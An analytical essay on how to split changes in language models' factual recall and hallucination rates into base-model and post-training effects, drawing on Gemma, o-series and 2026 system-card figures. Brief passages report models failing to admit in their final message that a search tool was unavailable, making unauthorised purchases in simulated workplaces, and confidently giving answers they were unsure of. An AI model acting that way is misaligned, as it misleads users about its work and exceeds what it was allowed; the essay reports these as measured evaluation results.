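The left side is the change users see. On the right, B₂ − B₁ is the change between base models, and P₂ − P₁ is the change in the post-training effect. If post-training makes the score eight points worse in both generations, P₂ − P₁ is zero, and comparing the assistants does not reveal the loss. The equation holds for any score, as long as all four models answer the same questions under the same scoring rule.

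Google is one of the few developers with published base models from two successive generations that have been tested for recall. Khalil and Mourad tested both generations of its 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on the surface areas of places.

| Accuracy on area questions | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.72 | 0.88 | +0.16 |
| Assistant, chat format | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
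| Post-training effect | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Gemma 3's base model did much better on geography than Gemma 2's, but a larger post-training loss more than cancelled the gain. Someone who saw only the assistants' scores might therefore conclude that Gemma 3 had learned slightly less about geography in pretraining. When the assistants get the base model's completion prompt, the split is almost the same, with a change of +0.16 in the base model's score and −0.22 in the post-training effect. The change in the post-training effect is also −0.21 when calculated from the ceilings.

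Without a base score, the equation has two unknowns. Khalil and Mourad also tested two Mistral assistants in the chat format. Mistral-Nemo scored 0.63 and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.72, a gain of 0.09, but only Nemo had a base version, which scored 0.71. The same two assistant scores therefore fit different explanations. If Small 3.2's base model would have scored 0.73, most of the gain came from less harmful post-training (+0.02 from the base and +0.07 from post-training). If it would have scored 0.88, the base improved by 0.17, and post-training lowered the score by 0.16, compared with 0.08 for Nemo.

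### How precise the Gemma figures are

Each Gemma score comes from the same 100 questions about a single relation. If we treat the models' answers as independent, the standard error of the change in the post-training effect is

√[Σ s(1 − s) / N] = 0.088

where s runs over the four scores and N is 100. The estimate of −0.21 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and the base model's gain of 0.16 is about 2.9. The fall of 0.05 between the assistants is only 0.7 standard errors, so the two may be equally good. The evidence that something changed in each part is therefore stronger than the evidence that the assistant got worse.

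Choosing each model's best wording on the scored questions also inflates some scores more than others, so the bias may not cancel out when the scores are subtracted. In Khalil and Mourad's full competition system, which covers six relations, the tuned weights score no lower than the base weights for Gemma 2 and 0.085 lower for Gemma 3. This difference is in the same direction but much smaller.

### Why the base model and the recipe don't separate cleanly

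Khalil and Mourad write that in the older Gemma generation "the same tuning carries only a quarter of the cost". But Google may well have changed its post-training recipe between generations. Even with the same recipe, the effect could have changed, because it also depends on the model being trained.

Suppose an unchanged post-training recipe makes a model lose a fixed proportion of what its base can recall. Gemma 2 lost 11%. At that rate, Gemma 3 would have lost about 0.10 instead of 0.08, which accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.21.

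But the model might instead lose the facts it holds least securely, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on new facts. Suppose the 16 areas that Gemma 3's base could recall and Gemma 2's could not were all this fragile. With an unchanged recipe, Gemma 3 could then have lost those 16 answers as well as the eight that Gemma 2 lost. That is a loss of 0.24, close to the measured 0.29, so most of the increase could have occurred without any change to Google's recipe.

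T(b, r) is the score of an assistant made from base b with recipe r. Changing the recipe contributes T(2, 2) − T(2, 1) on the new base and T(1, 2) − T(1, 1) on the old one. These differences need not be equal, and neither can be calculated from the two assistants Google released. Both Gemma bases and the Tülu 3 recipe are public, so outside researchers could apply that recipe to both bases. This would show whether Gemma 3's base loses more than the older base under the same recipe, but not what Google's own recipes did.

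Instruction data in late pretraining also makes it harder to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Suppose a developer's base model scores 60% and its assistant 70%. For the next generation, the developer moves some instruction data from SFT into midtraining, as the Allen Institute did in preparing Olmo 3 for post-training. The new base model scores 66%, partly because it handles the question format better, and the assistant still scores 70%. Under the equation, pretraining's contribution rises by six points and post-training's falls by six, although the assistant was trained on the same data.

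A third complication is that the post-training effect includes changes in how often a model declines to answer. Suppose an old and a new assistant share a base model, and the new one declines 30 of 100 questions, including 25 of the 50 that the old one got wrong. If its other answers are the same, its error rate halves even though it answers no more questions correctly. The equation correctly attributes the whole improvement to post-training, but it must be applied separately to the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to show that the improvement came from refusals.

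### Post-training and alignment work

Post-training includes alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, but much of it has other aims, such as better mathematics, code or writing style. A loss of recall in post-training may therefore have causes other than alignment, and Khalil and Mourad's results do not connect Gemma 3's loss to alignment training in particular.

Alignment work also extends beyond post-training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. If the change in pretraining data affected factual recall, the effect would already be in the base model, so subtracting the base model's score from the assistant's would remove it.

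Developers also differ on whether hallucination is an alignment problem. OpenAI reports Astra's hallucinations separately from its alignment results. Anthropic includes hallucination in its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 and calls it "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6.

Some alignment tests count false statements about the model's own work. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test measures how often the model fails to acknowledge this in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. Training can produce that improvement without helping the model recall more facts, such as people's birthplaces.

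### The rise from o1 to o3

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 on PersonQA, an internal test. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes the test as questions paired with publicly available facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison reprinted the results on his blog but could find no further published details of the test (Willison, 2025).

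OpenAI says PersonQA measures accuracy on attempted answers, but the reported figures don't fit that description. If o3 had been right in 59% of its attempts, it would have been wrong in the other 41%, but its reported hallucination rate is 33%. The figures make more sense as shares of all questions, with the model declining most of the rest. The table uses that reading, and its last three rows are calculations.

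| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

On this reading, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It may have had more knowledge than o1 and also guessed more often, or it may have had the same knowledge and declined less often. If o1 had been made to answer 29 more of the questions it declined per hundred, and had got 12 of them right, its results would have matched o3's exactly.

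Reinforcement learning that treats refusals like wrong answers can have this effect, as it did when Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B. A change in rewards may therefore plausibly explain o3's results, but OpenAI published no base-model scores for either model and no comparison in which only the reward changed. A different base model, more reinforcement learning or less training in declining to answer could each have contributed, and outsiders could not tell how much.

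### An independent index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* (Zieminski, 2026) lists the test's hallucination rates for three models from the spring of 2026: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

An 86% hallucination rate here does not mean that 86% of the answers were false. The index looks only at questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. With C as the share of all questions answered correctly and H as this rate, the share answered wrongly is

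W = H × (1 − C)

A model that answers half the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 86% of the rest gets 43% of all questions wrong and declines 7%. With the same knowledge and a rate of 36%, it would get 18% wrong and decline 32%.

This definition can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's PersonQA figures, o4-mini had a higher hallucination rate than o3, at 48% against 33%. Under the index's definition, the same answers give o3 the higher rate, at 80% against 75%. A trend line joining hallucination rates from the two tests would be meaningless.

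GPT-5.5's 86% rate means that it seldom declined when it couldn't answer correctly. This doesn't establish Zieminski's broader conclusion that GPT-5.5 is the worst of the flagship models for citations. It also doesn't show that post-training made the model more inclined to guess, because all three figures describe post-trained models. A base model that never declines has a rate of 100% by definition, however much it knows, so 86% could be an improvement on GPT-5.5's base model.

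### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes how the model was tested, includes an evaluation on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often Astra's response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, especially at settings that allow little reasoning.

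OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing prompts that users flagged can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of all prompts, but on different ones. On prompts that users flagged because the first model failed, the second will look far better, although neither is more accurate overall. OpenAI doesn't name the earlier models whose errors users flagged, so it is unclear how much this favours Astra over Sol.

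Each response also gets a single label, so a model can improve by making fewer claims or by declining to answer. OpenAI does not report the number of claims or the rate of refusals for this test. It does correct for length in its health evaluations, where longer answers tend to score higher. On the test for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. On a test that counts any error in a response, longer answers would tend to score worse. Astra's health answers were about as long as Sol's, so shorter answers may not explain its improvement here, but the health evaluations use different prompts.

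Even a complete set of counts would not identify the cause, because OpenAI changed several stages of training together. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The larger gain at low reasoning settings suggests that Astra does not need long reasoning to avoid errors. A better base model could produce that pattern, but so could reinforcement learning that makes the model more likely to give a known answer immediately, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

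The card's hallucination results include no base-model score. It has other results headed "Base Model", but these come from the finished assistants without a confirmation policy, which is an instruction about when to ask the user for approval. In simulated workplaces, adding this policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0%. These figures don't measure factual recall, but they show that new instructions can more than halve a failure rate without further training. A chatbot's factual error rate might also change when its developer rewrites the instructions.

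Comparing cards from different years is harder still. OpenAI used PersonQA and SimpleQA for o3, but it used flagged conversations for GPT-5.5, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, and again for Astra. OpenAI also notes that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch, so two cards can give different scores under the same model name.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions without documents less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were correct. As with o1 and o3, the newer model answered more questions, and someone who looked only at the number of correct answers would think it had improved.

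*Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, said it was unsure about 55.2% of questions on a multilingual factual test and answered 12.1% incorrectly. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, it was right on 73% of the questions it attempted. The summary describes the model as well calibrated because it preferred "unsure" to wrong answers, but these shares don't measure calibration. In what Anthropic called "a surprising number of cases", Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure about.

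The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares that model mainly with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are also finished assistants. But Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, in a test of simulated influence campaigns. Giving factual questions to both this variant and the released model would help show whether safety training affects recall or refusals. This comparison would still not measure the full effect of post-training, because the helpful-only variant is also post-trained.

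### What developers would need to publish

Developers could make it possible to tell whether a change in error rates came from the base model or from post-training without releasing any weights. At a minimum, they would need to test four models on the same questions: the old and new base models and the assistants made from them. For each model, they would report the shares of questions it answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer. If both assistants came from the same base model, three models would be enough, and the developer would need to disclose the shared base.

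Scores depend on the test conditions, so all four models should answer a completion prompt with the same worked examples, and the assistants should also answer in their chat format. A second run in which every model has to answer would separate differences in recall from differences in refusal rates. The developer should state which checkpoint it calls the base model and whether that checkpoint's training included instruction data.

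The test also needs enough questions to detect a change in the post-training effect. If answers are independent, the standard error of that change is at most 1/√N for N questions. This bound is 10 percentage points for 100 questions and about 1.5 for the 4,326 in SimpleQA. Detecting a change of five points at two standard errors would require up to 1,600 questions.

These figures would show how much of a change in error rate came from the base model and how much from post-training. To measure the contributions of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning separately, developers would also have to publish scores after each stage for both generations. To find out whether a new post-training recipe is better than the old one, they would need to apply both to the same base model.
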